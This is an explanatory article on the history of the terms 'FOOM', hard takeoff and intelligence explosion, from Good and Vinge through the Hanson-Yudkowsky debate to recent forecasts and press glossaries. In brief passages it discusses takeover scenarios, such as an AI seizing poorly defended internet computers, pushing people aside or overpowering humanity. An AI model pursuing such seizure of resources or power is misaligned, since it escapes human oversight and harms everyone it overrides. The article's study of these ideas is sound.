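# FOOM, hard takeoff and intelligence explosion in popular coverage of AI

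## When AI arrives, how fast it then improves, and how smoothly

"FOOM", "hard takeoff", "fast takeoff" and "intelligence explosion" all refer to the idea that AI could improve very quickly once it does its own research. "FOOM" imitates the sound of an explosion, and writers have used it since a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Futurists and AI researchers used these terms before journalists did, and in 2026 the press also took up "recursive self-improvement". Forecasters treat when AI will arrive, how fast it will then improve and how smoothly as separate questions, and a person can hold almost any combination of answers. General readers, however, often take a fast takeoff to mean that AI will arrive soon, or that superintelligence will appear overnight.

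Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can do, though writers set the bar at different levels. Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, wrote in its *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) of systems "generally smarter than humans". Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, sets a slightly lower bar: AI that can do about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), by a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, defines it as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice as large as the best humans' lead over the median professional.

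A timeline, in this literature, is a forecast of when a named milestone such as AGI will arrive. The takeoff is the period between that milestone and a second one, usually superintelligence; the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it those two ends in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Takeoff speed is then a length of time:

*D* = (date of superintelligence) − (date of AGI)

A fast or hard takeoff has a small *D*, and a slow or soft takeoff has a large one. The word "speed" can be slightly confusing here because *D* is a duration, so a higher speed means a smaller *D*.

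The usual reason for expecting a small *D* is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI improves the process that builds AI, and each gain helps to produce the next. The statistician I. J. Good described such a loop in 1965. By the arithmetic in Davidson's report, if AI takes over half of the tasks in AI research and keeps up with the people who used to do them, the human researchers can put all their time into the other half, and research goes at least twice as fast. If AI does three quarters of the tasks, research goes at least four times as fast. In general, if AI does a share *x* of the tasks, research goes at least 1/(1 − *x*) times as fast. Faster research then lets AI take on the remaining tasks sooner.

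### Four forecasts

Imagine four forecasters, each with a date for AGI and a date for superintelligence.

| Forecaster | AGI | Superintelligence | *D* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ada | 1 January 2028 | 22 January 2028 | three weeks |
| Ben | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2043 | fifteen years |
| Cleo | 1 January 2050 | 22 January 2050 | three weeks |
| Dan | 1 January 2050 | 1 January 2065 | fifteen years |

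Ada and Cleo both expect a fast takeoff, but Cleo expects it 22 years later than Ada. The term "fast takeoff" describes *D*, so knowing that Cleo expects one doesn't tell a reader when Cleo thinks AI will arrive. Ada and Ben would both agree with "AGI by 2028", but that phrase doesn't specify *D*. Ada thinks people will have three weeks to get used to AGI before something far stronger appears, and Ben thinks they will have fifteen years.

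A slow takeoff doesn't have to be a late one. Ben expects a slow takeoff and Cleo a fast one, but Ben expects superintelligence seven years earlier than Cleo does.

In February 2023, a footnote to Sam Altman's *Planning for AGI and beyond* separated two questions: whether AGI would come soon or far in the future, and whether the takeoff from the first AGI to more powerful successors would be slow or fast. Altman wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest of the four combinations was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". They expected an early AGI to make coordination easier and to leave less of a "compute overhang", meaning computing power that already exists when AGI arrives and that it could use at once. A slow takeoff would then give people time to learn by experiment how to make the systems safe. In the main text, Altman added that even a transition that starts slowly would probably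 go quickly in its final stages.

Forecasters still separate the question of when AI will arrive from how fast it will then improve. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, published a small model of how AI research might become automated, titled *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Kwa wrote that the model was about timelines, not takeoff. It has no separate term for "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. If AI became superhuman at that skill, progress afterward could be much faster than the model allows.

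Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Model, gave estimates for both the timeline and the takeoff in December 2025. Lifland's median arrival date was mid-2032, with a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arrival after 2085. Lifland measured the takeoff from an "Automated Coder", an AI that could replace the whole coding staff of a company building AGI, and gave a 30% chance of reaching superintelligence within one year and 60% within three. Lifland was therefore unsure of the arrival date by more than half a century, but still thought the takeoff would probably take no more than three years.

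The forecast dates have since changed a lot. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The 2027 date alone doesn't show how long they expect it to take to get from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence.

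### Where the count starts and stops

*D* depends on two definitions. Suppose everyone agrees that AI will be able to do the office work of an average professional in 2028, match the top experts in every field in 2031, be far better than any single human in 2032, and outperform all human experts working together in 2036.

| | Superintelligence means far better than any one human (2032) | Superintelligence means better than all experts together (2036) |
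| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI means an average professional (2028) | *D* = 4 years | *D* = 8 years |
| AGI means the top experts (2031) | *D* = 1 year | *D* = 5 years |

The same forecast of events can give a takeoff of anywhere from one to eight years, depending on which system is called AGI. Applying the term to a weaker system makes the arrival date earlier and the takeoff slower. In a 2026 essay for Planned Obsolescence, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra writes that she suspects many of the very shortest timelines result from using a weaker definition.

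The arrival date can vary even more than *D*, depending on how AGI is defined. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. Either could serve as a definition of AGI. The AI Futures Project has largely stopped using the term for this sort of reason, and forecasts narrower milestones such as the Automated Coder.

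Davidson's report, now out of date as a forecast, has the same problem. Davidson measured the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to when it could readily automate 100%. He called the starting point "fairly arbitrary". A single success such as automated driving might have met a 5% threshold, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

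The calculation estimates how much more "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) developers need to train the 100% system than the 20% one, and how quickly they could reach that amount. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times as much. If effective compute in the largest training run grew tenfold every two years, or about threefold a year, that increase would take eight years. Treating bottlenecks more carefully raised the estimate to about twelve years, and letting AI automate part of the research along the way lowered it to about five. Davidson and colleagues then ran 10,000 simulations with varied assumptions. The median was 2.9 years, with a tenth of the runs under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5.

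Those 2.9 years end roughly where AGI begins, so they are not *D*. Davidson's best guess for the stretch from AGI to superintelligence was less than a year. His "three years" therefore hardly overlaps with a period counted from AGI, as Bostrom's is. When Davidson counted only the tasks in software and hardware research instead of all cognitive tasks, the median from the simulations rose to 4.3 years. This is because research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy. By the time AI could do a fifth of all cognitive work, it might already be doing most of the research, so a count that starts at a fifth of the research starts earlier.

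Davidson's median date for the 100% milestone, reported in a separate table, was 2043. That date now looks too late. Computing power and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson assumed, and with newer data the same model puts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project.

The year and *D* are still related. When Davidson reran the simulations assuming that AGI needs about 100,000 times less computing to train, the median arrival date moved from 2043 to late 2033, and the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7. If AGI is easier to build, it comes earlier and takeoff is shorter. But for a given level of difficulty, a slower takeoff brings AGI sooner, because useful but weaker systems appear earlier and help with the research.

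In his footnote, Altman also assumed that early AGI would mean a slow takeoff, but for a different reason, that fewer idle chips would be waiting for it. In the AI Futures Model, early arrival and fast takeoff go together. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, was not convinced, because the computing power accumulated during a long wait might make the takeoff extremely fast. An arrival date is therefore weak evidence about *D*, and informed people disagree about whether early arrival makes a fast takeoff more or less likely.

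### Fast without a jump

A takeoff can be short without being sudden. If a measure of AI capability doubles every month for a year, it ends at 4,096 times its starting value, but no month brings a bigger proportional gain than the month before, and anyone plotting the curve could have predicted the next point. A takeoff can also be slow despite a sudden jump, as it would be if one training run delivered ten years' worth of progress in a day but researchers then needed another fifteen years to reach superintelligence.

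Writers usually call progress without jumps "continuous" and progress with jumps "discontinuous". An AI safety textbook from the French center CeSIA treats speed as a measure of how quickly AI becomes superintelligent and continuity as a measure of "surprise". *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, begins with the observation that people often confuse speed with continuity. The two are easy to confuse because a jump is also the fastest possible way to make a given amount of progress.

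In Davidson's simulations, a very fast takeoff does not depend on jumps in AI capabilities. The simulations assume that capabilities rise continuously with more computing and better algorithms, with almost no jumps, and they still put a 10% chance on a takeoff of 0.8 years or less. Davidson raised that chance to 20% in a personal estimate, mostly to allow for jumps. The estimate included a probability of about 6% for a large jump near the human level, meaning more than ten years of progress, at the earlier rate, all at once.

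In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Scott Alexander compared a takeoff that is continuous but fast to the face of Mount Everest. Each point on the face is barely higher than the next one a millimeter away, but it is so steep that it would be a terrible place to ski. Alexander admitted he had called scenarios like Davidson's a "slow takeoff", which Davidson considers a misnomer.

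The distinction also helps with reading company statements. The technology news site The Decoder reported that OpenAI later no longer expected AGI to come from one dramatic breakthrough, but from steady, incremental improvement. That forecast is about smoothness and leaves speed open, since the increments could take ten months or ten years.

### What AI could do and what it has changed

So far *D* has measured what AI is able to do. Its effects on the world may follow a different timeline, so Davidson separates the "capabilities takeoff" from the "impact takeoff". In the milestone "AI could readily automate 20% of tasks", "readily" means that organizations would profit from making the change and could finish the engineering within a year if they gave it priority, even if they have not yet begun. Davidson calculated that AI at this level could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.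 The world economy was then about $100 trillion, roughly half of it went to pay for labor, and a fifth of that half is $10 trillion. This is a potential gain, and even the 100% milestone could pass while most offices were still working much as before.

Davidson expected the impact takeoff to be generally the slower of the two, because caution and other factors delay the use of new systems. But he thought competition could shorten the delays in strategically important fields, and AI well beyond human ability might remove them by speeding up its own deployment or pushing people aside. In that case, most of the impact could come suddenly after years in which little seemed to happen.

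Takeoff can also be measured from an economic effect to a capability, which can produce a negative interval. Suppose AI becomes able to add $10 trillion a year to the economy in 2030, but slow adoption delays the actual gains until 2036, and AI becomes capable of overpowering humanity in 2033. The interval from the gains to that capability is minus three years. These dates are invented, but Davidson thought a negative interval of this kind plausible. Writers who measure takeoff by economic output, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano did when he defined a slow takeoff in 2018, are measuring something different from those who test what the newest model can do. Ordinary growth figures cannot show whether a takeoff in capability has begun.

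## From "intelligence explosion" to "FOOM", 1965 to 2013

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper mostly about how brains store and recall meaning. The argument for the explosion takes up one paragraph near the beginning. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could improve on its own design. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave people far behind, and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

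The loop begins with a machine that is already far better than any human designer. Good needed a separate argument for how engineers could build that first machine, and he gave one in reply to B. V. Bowden. Bowden had argued on British television in 1962 that nobody needed a machine only as intelligent as a person, because people could already produce human brains more easily by having children. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be a waste of money. But if engineers could build one, he thought it "fairly probable" that they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. He didn't say how long that step would take.

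Good also didn't say how long the explosion would take, in the paragraph that introduces it or in his conclusions. In the conclusions, he did say it was more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. One passing remark suggests a moderate pace. Good mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job, and he answered that such a machine could "gradually improve itself out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment.

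Some simple arithmetic shows how much this leaves open. Suppose the first machine takes a time *T* to design its successor, and each later generation takes *r* times as long as the one before. If *r* is less than 1, the whole series, however many generations it has, takes less than

*T* / (1 − *r*)

If *r* is one half, the whole process takes up to two months when *T* is one month, and up to twenty years when *T* is ten years. If *r* is 1, the machines keep improving but the process never speeds up. Good's argument doesn't specify *T* or *r*, so it is compatible with both Ada's three weeks and Ben's fifteen years.

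Six years earlier Good had made a claim about speed, but for a different reason. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a lecture for IBM, described a machine costing perhaps $100 million that could start designing a better one, at which point an "explosion" would clearly occur. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years to develop, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between the early 1970s and the late 1980s. He also suspected that no mechanical brain would be much use until it was close to a "critical size". In that case the world would go from no very good machines to large numbers of superb ones after "only a very short transition period".

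The threshold makes the transition short here, regardless of how fast the design loop runs. Good therefore wanted researchers to keep simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, which he thought would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. Altman makes a similar case for a slow takeoff in his 2023 footnote.

Others had come close to these ideas before Good. In 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann described a critical size above which machines that build machines could become "explosive", each producing others more complex than itself (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments about dangerous AI). In 1951 Alan Turing thought that machines, once they had begun to think, would not take long to outstrip "our feeble powers". But later writers on the subject usually quote Good's 1965 paragraph, in which he doesn't say how long an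 intelligence explosion would take.

### Vinge's singularity and Kurzweil's

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, quoted that paragraph in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of intelligence greater than human, and thought people's models of the world would stop working at that point. He described four possible routes to it: AI, large computer networks that "wake up", links between people and computers close enough to make the users superhuman, and biological improvements to the brain.

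Vinge expected this within thirty years. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for the previous thirty, so Vinge gave specific dates. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, which is now four years away.

Vinge also made an argument about speed, which Good's 1965 paragraph lacks. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works. People can try out possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such trials at much higher speeds would make another difference of that size. He saw no reason why they wouldn't create still more intelligent successors "on a still-shorter time scale", which in the arithmetic above means an *r* below 1. He thought the change might come "in the blink of an eye", and that the event that set it off would probably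 surprise even the researchers involved. When he asked what the world would look like afterward, he meant after "a month or two (or a day or two)".

The 1993 essay attached both a range of years and a suggestion of great speed to the word "Singularity". The inventor Ray Kurzweil then made the word far better known and changed its meaning. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) defined it as a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that it irreversibly transforms human life. In his account, people merge with their technology during this period, so they are not simply left behind.

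Vinge and Kurzweil both cited von Neumann's remark that ever-accelerating progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge noted that von Neumann was apparently thinking of normal progress, whereas Vinge himself saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. Kurzweil made acceleration his main theme.

He estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If one starts from the rate in 2000 and counts each decade at the rate it reaches by its end, the twenty-first century brings

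10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460

years' worth of progress at the old rate, and Kurzweil's own figure is "on the order of twenty thousand". Half of the total falls in the last decade. The growth is still continuous, without a jump anywhere. Kurzweil wrote that growth would come to look "essentially vertical" while remaining finite, and that it would seem to rupture history mainly to people who had not enhanced themselves.

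Kurzweil illustrates how smooth growth can surprise people with a lake whose lily pads double every few days. The owner goes on vacation when they cover less than 1% of the water and comes home a few weeks later to find the whole lake covered, because seven doublings multiply the area by 128. The book does include one prediction of abrupt change, an epigraph in which another writer, Michael Anissimov, expected a "fundamental discontinuity" once a superhuman intelligence began to improve itself, but Kurzweil's own text under it is about exponential curves.

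Kurzweil dated the reverse engineering of the human brain to 2029 and the Singularity to 2045, according to a summary of the book by MIT Libraries (2011). No year stands out on a smooth exponential curve, so he chose the point at which the computing hardware produced would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, AI Impacts' review of the forecast, found it unclear why that level should mark any particular event, or why the changes Kurzweil expected in the early 2030s would not already be disruptive enough to count. The objection seems fair, because the 2045 date depends on a threshold Kurzweil picked and doesn't imply that anything sudden will happen that year.

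| | What happens | When | How fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good, 1959 | A good enough machine designs a better one | Roughly 1972 to 1989 | "A very short transition period" |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine designs better ones | Probably before 2001 | No duration |
| Vinge, 1993 | Intelligence greater than human appears | 2005 to 2030 | Perhaps "the blink of an eye" |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | People merge with fast-improving technology | 2045 | Smooth exponential growth over decades |

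Others had used "Singularity" for acceleration in general before Kurzweil did. A letter printed in *Dr. Dobb's Journal* in March 2000 complained that people now often used the word for the rapid pace of change and for graphs that shoot upward, which was not its historical meaning. According to the letter, the word first referred to a mathematical function that runs to infinity, then to the center of a black hole, then to a breakdown in people's ability to understand the future, and then to infinities again. Neither Vinge nor Kurzweil insisted on infinity. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, compared the Singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, which is difficult to see past from outside.

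Philosophers added another sense of "singularity". Chalmers wrote in *The Singularity* that the intelligence explosion was now often known by that name. By then the word could mean Good's loop, Vinge's first superhuman mind or the steep part of Kurzweil's curve.

### Hard and soft takeoff

The vocabulary of takeoff developed among a smaller group. The Extropians mailing list, which started in 1991, brought together transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds. Vinge joined one of its discussions, and Hanson and Yudkowsky were regulars.

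In November 1996, twelve years before their famous debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about the speed of self-improvement. Yudkowsky (1996) wrote that a smarter being is better able to invent still smarter beings, and "that's why everything goes to infinity". Hanson replied that the outcome depends on how much harder it becomes to invent smarter beings as intelligence rises.

This disagreement is about *r*, the time one generation of improvement takes divided by the time the previous one took. Suppose each generation designs twice as fast as the last. If the next improvement is one and a half times as hard to find, *r* is 1.5/2, or 0.75, and the process speeds up. If it is three times as hard, *r* is 3/2, and each generation takes longer than the last. Good assumed that better designers would be enough for an explosion, but Hanson objected that the difficulty of the work matters just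 as much.

In 1998 Hanson organized a more formal discussion of Vinge's idea. He invited 34 people to comment and 13 did, as he recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Vinge answered them, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September. On the second day Hanson called timing the central issue in *Singularity* (1998), a message on "clarifying timing claims". He argued that hardly anyone would deny that humanity's descendants might achieve almost anything in a billion years, so the interesting claims were about when they would do it.

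Vinge's reply, which Hanson forwarded to the list on 16 September, contains the earliest use of "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" that this report documents. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, sorted the possible futures into three: the singularity doesn't happen or nobody can recognize it, "we have a hard takeoff", or "we have a soft takeoff". He didn't define either term, which suggests that he expected subscribers to know or at least guess what they meant. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky's message about the step from human to superhuman AI said that enhancing human intelligence would have "a relatively long takeoff time". He was using "takeoff" for something with a duration, much as forecasters do now.

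Someone may well have used "hard takeoff" before Vinge did. Muehlhauser first wrote that the list's discussions from before 1998 were private, by agreement among the subscribers, and that publishing them would require permission from everyone involved. The programmer Wei Dai then pointed out that the public archive also has posts from 1996 and 1997, and Muehlhauser replied that he had probably got the year wrong. Historians of the term still can't easily check the messages from 1991 to 1995. The term could also have come up earlier in conversation or on other lists.

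In his 1998 message, Vinge also ranked several scenarios, though he called betting on them "really foolish". He put first a "very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution", in which superhuman intelligence arises from vast numbers of small connected devices. Second was no singularity, because programmers never learn to manage complex software. Enhanced human intelligence tied for third with a scenario from Gregory Stock's book *Metaman*, in which society and its technology together form the superhuman entity. Vinge expected that one to be a very "gentle" takeoff, and recalled that an audience member at a 1982 AI conference had thought it happened centuries ago.

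The scenario he considered most likely was thus very fast but did not start in one machine or laboratory, so in 1998 a hard takeoff did not have to be local.

Seven years later, in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) specified how long the transition through the Singularity would take in a soft or a hard takeoff. A soft takeoff would take years, and people might disagree even about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff would take a very short time, "perhaps less than 100 hours", with no obvious warning signs. His definition of "hard" therefore combines a short *D* with suddenness, two properties that later forecasters separated. He saw many reasons for hope if the takeoff was soft, but found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one, which he compared to an avalanche or an earthquake.

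Vinge listed Kurzweil's new book as an example of a soft takeoff, so the best-known date for the singularity, 2045, came from a scenario that was slow in Vinge's terms. A newspaper reader who heard that the singularity would come in 2045 and that it would happen in hours was hearing parts of two incompatible forecasts.

The difference in grammar probably helps explain why people ask when the singularity will happen but how fast the takeoff will be. Vinge used "singularity" for an event, while "takeoff" describes the passage through it. Kurzweil's bestselling book then gave the event a single memorable year. That date has persisted. The New Republic's *The Prophet*, a review of the sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, again reports that Kurzweil expects the singularity by the middle of the century.

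The division was never strict. *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?*, an article from March 2006, begins with Kurzweil's forecast that machines would pass a true Turing test, by conversing as well as a person, in 2029. In the title, "takeoff point" means a moment that can be near or far, so within a year of Vinge's talk another writer had linked the word to a date.

### The debate on Overcoming Bias

In November 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed their argument on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts and some of the comments they left under each other's posts.

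Hanson began on 12 November with an imaginary company called UberTool. People use tools to improve other tools, and sometimes a whole set of tools can be used to improve one another, which Hanson called a storm of mutual improvement. He wrote that such storms usually end quickly, and that no more than three in human history had been large and long enough to change the growth rate of the world economy. UberTool plans to start one in private. It will sell a few minor patents but keep its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked readers what would convince them, as investors, that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

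Yudkowsky answered that the company would need an innovation comparable to the invention of animal or human brains. He thought farming, which Hanson counted among the great transitions, was too low a standard. But if an innovation looked much larger than farming, he saw no reason to expect its effect to be smaller than farming's.

The next day Hanson gave a real example, Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools and led a team that set out to do it. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the first mouse seen in public, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. Hanson argued that if self-improving tools could ever carry a small group far ahead of everyone else, they should have done so for this team. Instead, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed.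 Its tools do not seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

Hanson thought that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ideas, and that a small team cannot produce them all, however good its first idea is. These insights usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users, so he doubted that traveling through time to see a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He then asked why, if the UberTool plan was unreasonable, anyone should expect a small group of AI minds, or a single one, to improve itself rapidly and take over the world.

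On 16 November, he turned to who would benefit and listed factors that determine how far the best competitor in a race pulls ahead of the rest. The leader gains if early wins make later wins easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial design choices. Rivals catch up if they can learn what the leader is doing, if everyone uses the same standards, or if firms need supplies from one another.

In Hanson's view, our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other on Earth, but the gains from farming and industry were much less unequal. He attributed the change mainly to information leaking more easily, and considered it a good sign for the next big innovation.

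Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's title for this post, *Friendliness Factors*, was needlessly confusing. By a friendly AI he meant one with benevolent goals, and such an AI might still be far more powerful than everyone else. He wrote that "Local vs. Global Takeoff" would have been a better title.

After Hanson reworded a sentence, Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added some of his own. One of these, "recursivity", was central to his argument. It is the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work or changes its structure. Engelbart's laboratory produced software, but the people who used it had the same brains as before. An AI that improves its own design also changes the system that will make the next improvement. Yudkowsky believed that recursivity, along with the way early gains build on one another, explained why human brains had taken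 over the world and Engelbart had not.

He also gave a reason why a leader might keep its lead. Good designs tend to spread because anyone can copy them unless a patent prevents it, but two users can't both have all the computing power. An AI that took over all the poorly defended computers on the internet could then defend them against other AIs.

Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood "recursivity", and that he didn't see why early wins should help an AI more than they helped a team of people with tools. The two men were still far from settling this in the book's later chapters, which include Yudkowsky's *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive* and Hanson's *Shared AI Wins*, *Dreams of Autarky* and *Beware Hockey-Stick Plans*.

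Each side's historical examples have an obvious weakness. Engelbart's team tested whether better tools make people much better at building tools, which is only part of what Yudkowsky was predicting. On the other side, species evolving brains could not read about a rival's successful design and copy it, as competing AI companies can today. Hanson himself says the answer depends on how easily information leaks, which can be observed for AI.

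They disagreed about speed, as they had in 1996, but speed and locality are different questions. A takeoff would be fast and global if AI made the world economy grow tenfold in a year while a hundred companies kept about the same shares of it. It would be slow and local if one company raised its share of the economy from 1% to 90% over thirty years. Hanson described history as a series of new "growth modes", each faster than the last, so he could hardly rule out rapid growth in principle. In these posts he mainly objected to the idea that one small group could achieve it alone and keep the gains.

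Yudkowsky expected the increase in intelligence to be both fast and local, meaning that one system would pull far ahead of everyone else. A great deal would then depend on that system's goals.

### The word "FOOM"

In his first four posts, Hanson wrote of a "burst", a "storm" and a "tool-takeoff scenario". The word "foom" does not appear in those posts or in the comments that the book prints with them. Its earliest known use is in Hanson's post of 19 November 2008, three days after *Friendliness Factors*. *AI Go Foom* is the first chapter in the book's main sequence, and Hanson used the word again in the title of *Emulations Go Foom*, about computer copies of human brains.

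The date is consistent with the book's contents, but it doesn't prove that Hanson invented the word. The book includes only a selection of the comments, and nobody seems to have established whether Yudkowsky or someone else had already used it in conversation or on another site. The safest claim is that Hanson, who doubted that a foom would happen, brought the word into the debate in the week after it began.

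The word could confuse newcomers. On 26 July 2011, a reader named Markus Ramikin asked on the discussion page of LessWrong's wiki what FOOM stood for. Ramikin had assumed it was an acronym and had skimmed several of the posts without finding an explanation, because everyone used the word as if its meaning were obvious. The wiki itself only redirected "FOOM" to its page about the debate.

Another user, Nic Smith, replied about eight hours later that "FOOM" was not an acronym, but shorthand for "a hard takeoff intelligence explosion". Smith also changed the redirect to point to the wiki's intelligence explosion page. In the archived version of the wiki, the same address leads to a third page, LessWrong's *AI takeoff*. The wiki's editors were evidently unsure which older term "FOOM" was a synonym for. Smith's definition combines Vinge's term with Good's and does not specify whether the explosion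 happens in one system or many.

Ramikin asked the question about a month after Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, in late June 2011. LessWrong gives the date as "Wednesday June 30", though 30 June was a Thursday that year. For some time the debate was hard to follow for anyone who hadn't been there, because the audio recordings on LessWrong's page were poor, the links to them later stopped working, and an early transcript was only partial. Hanson wrote two posts about the debate, *Debating Yudkowsky* and *Foom Debate, Again*.

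In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, where Yudkowsky was a research fellow, published the whole exchange as a free ebook of more than 700 pages. It includes guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller, a transcript of the 2011 debate and a long summary by Kaj Sotala. The institute put "AI-Foom" in the title, so the blog term became the name of the debate. The foreword finally defines the term, describing the question as whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own capabilities "very quickly (a.k.a. 'foom')".

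That definition mentions only speed. The book's last and longest chapter is Yudkowsky's technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. It begins with Good's paragraph from 1965 and treats the explosion as a problem about growth rates, namely how much further improvement an AI gets from putting its gains back into its own intelligence. Yudkowsky still treated locality as a separate question, in a section on "Local versus Distributed Intelligence Explosions", but a reader who learned the word from the foreword would not have known that locality was in dispute.

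## How the words reached newspapers and magazines

*Time* put the singularity on the cover of its 21 February 2011 issue, four months before Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at Jane Street. Lev Grossman's article, "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal", begins with Kurzweil's appearance on the television game show *I've Got a Secret* in 1965, the year of Good's paper. Grossman wrote that the idea sounds like science fiction but is "a serious hypothesis". The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes advanced technology, called the coverage generally favorable.

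Kurzweil supplied the word and the date. In his book the date marks a level of computing power, but TIME's headline made it the date when people stop dying. The Week's *TIME's report on our robotic future* then reduced the feature to five "incredible predictions", including that people alive in 2045 would become "functionally immortal" and that the dead would come back to life. Neither the headline nor these two predictions indicates whether the change would take hours or decades, which was the difference between Vinge's hard and soft takeoffs.

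### *The New Yorker* on Bostrom, 2015

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a bestseller and brought "intelligence explosion" to a wider public. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a long profile of Bostrom for *The New Yorker*, Raffi Khatchadourian (2015) defined it as "a speculative event" in which an AI gains the ability to improve itself and "in short order" far exceeds the human brain. Good's paragraph, which Khatchadourian also quotes, does not include the phrase "in short order". Good also started with a machine that already far surpassed people at everything, while Khatchadourian's definition requires only an AI that can improve itself.

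The *New Yorker* article describes the intelligence explosion but doesn't include the word "takeoff", which Bostrom's book had used, so it gives readers no name for how long the explosion takes.

Khatchadourian separated speed from date near the beginning, by quoting Bostrom's comparison of humanity to children playing with a bomb: "We have little idea when the detonation will occur". But he later wrote that Bostrom's concerns largely depend on "a simple question of timing", and the experts who respond mostly talk about dates. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford thought AI was "eons away". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought nobody responsible would expect anything remotely like it within five to ten years. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, expected it "no sooner than 2070".

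These answers don't address how fast a takeoff would be. Cleo, who expects AGI in 2050 and superintelligence three weeks later, could agree with Etzioni. If Hinton persuaded her to move AGI to 2070, she could still expect superintelligence three weeks later. The dates matter to Bostrom because he worries that learning to control a superintelligent machine will take longer than building one, and a late arrival leaves more time for that work. A slow takeoff would too, but nobody in the article gives an estimate for it.

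Bostrom also described how superintelligence could arrive suddenly without an intelligence explosion. Researchers might spend decades bringing an AI to the level of a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then the "village idiot". Since the brains of the village idiot and the scientific genius are nearly identical, the next small step could take the AI past both. The change would seem sudden because the range of human intelligence is so narrow, and the AI wouldn't have to improve itself.

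Some of the article's skepticism is about a claim Good never made. Khatchadourian asks whether intelligence can grow "as Good imagined", with IQ points rising like a rocketing stock price, but Good's 1965 paragraph gives no growth curve. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who had known Good, recalled that Good had called many of his own ideas "partly baked". Horvitz was struck that people outside the field now studied this one like a Bible.

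### The glossaries of 2023

After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, publications began explaining AI jargon to general readers. TIME's *The A to Z of Artificial Intelligence*, from 2023, defines "intelligence explosion" as a hypothetical scenario in which an AI reaches a certain level of intelligence, gains power over its own training and rapidly becomes more intelligent as it improves itself. It lists "singularity" and "recursive self improvement" as other names for the idea.

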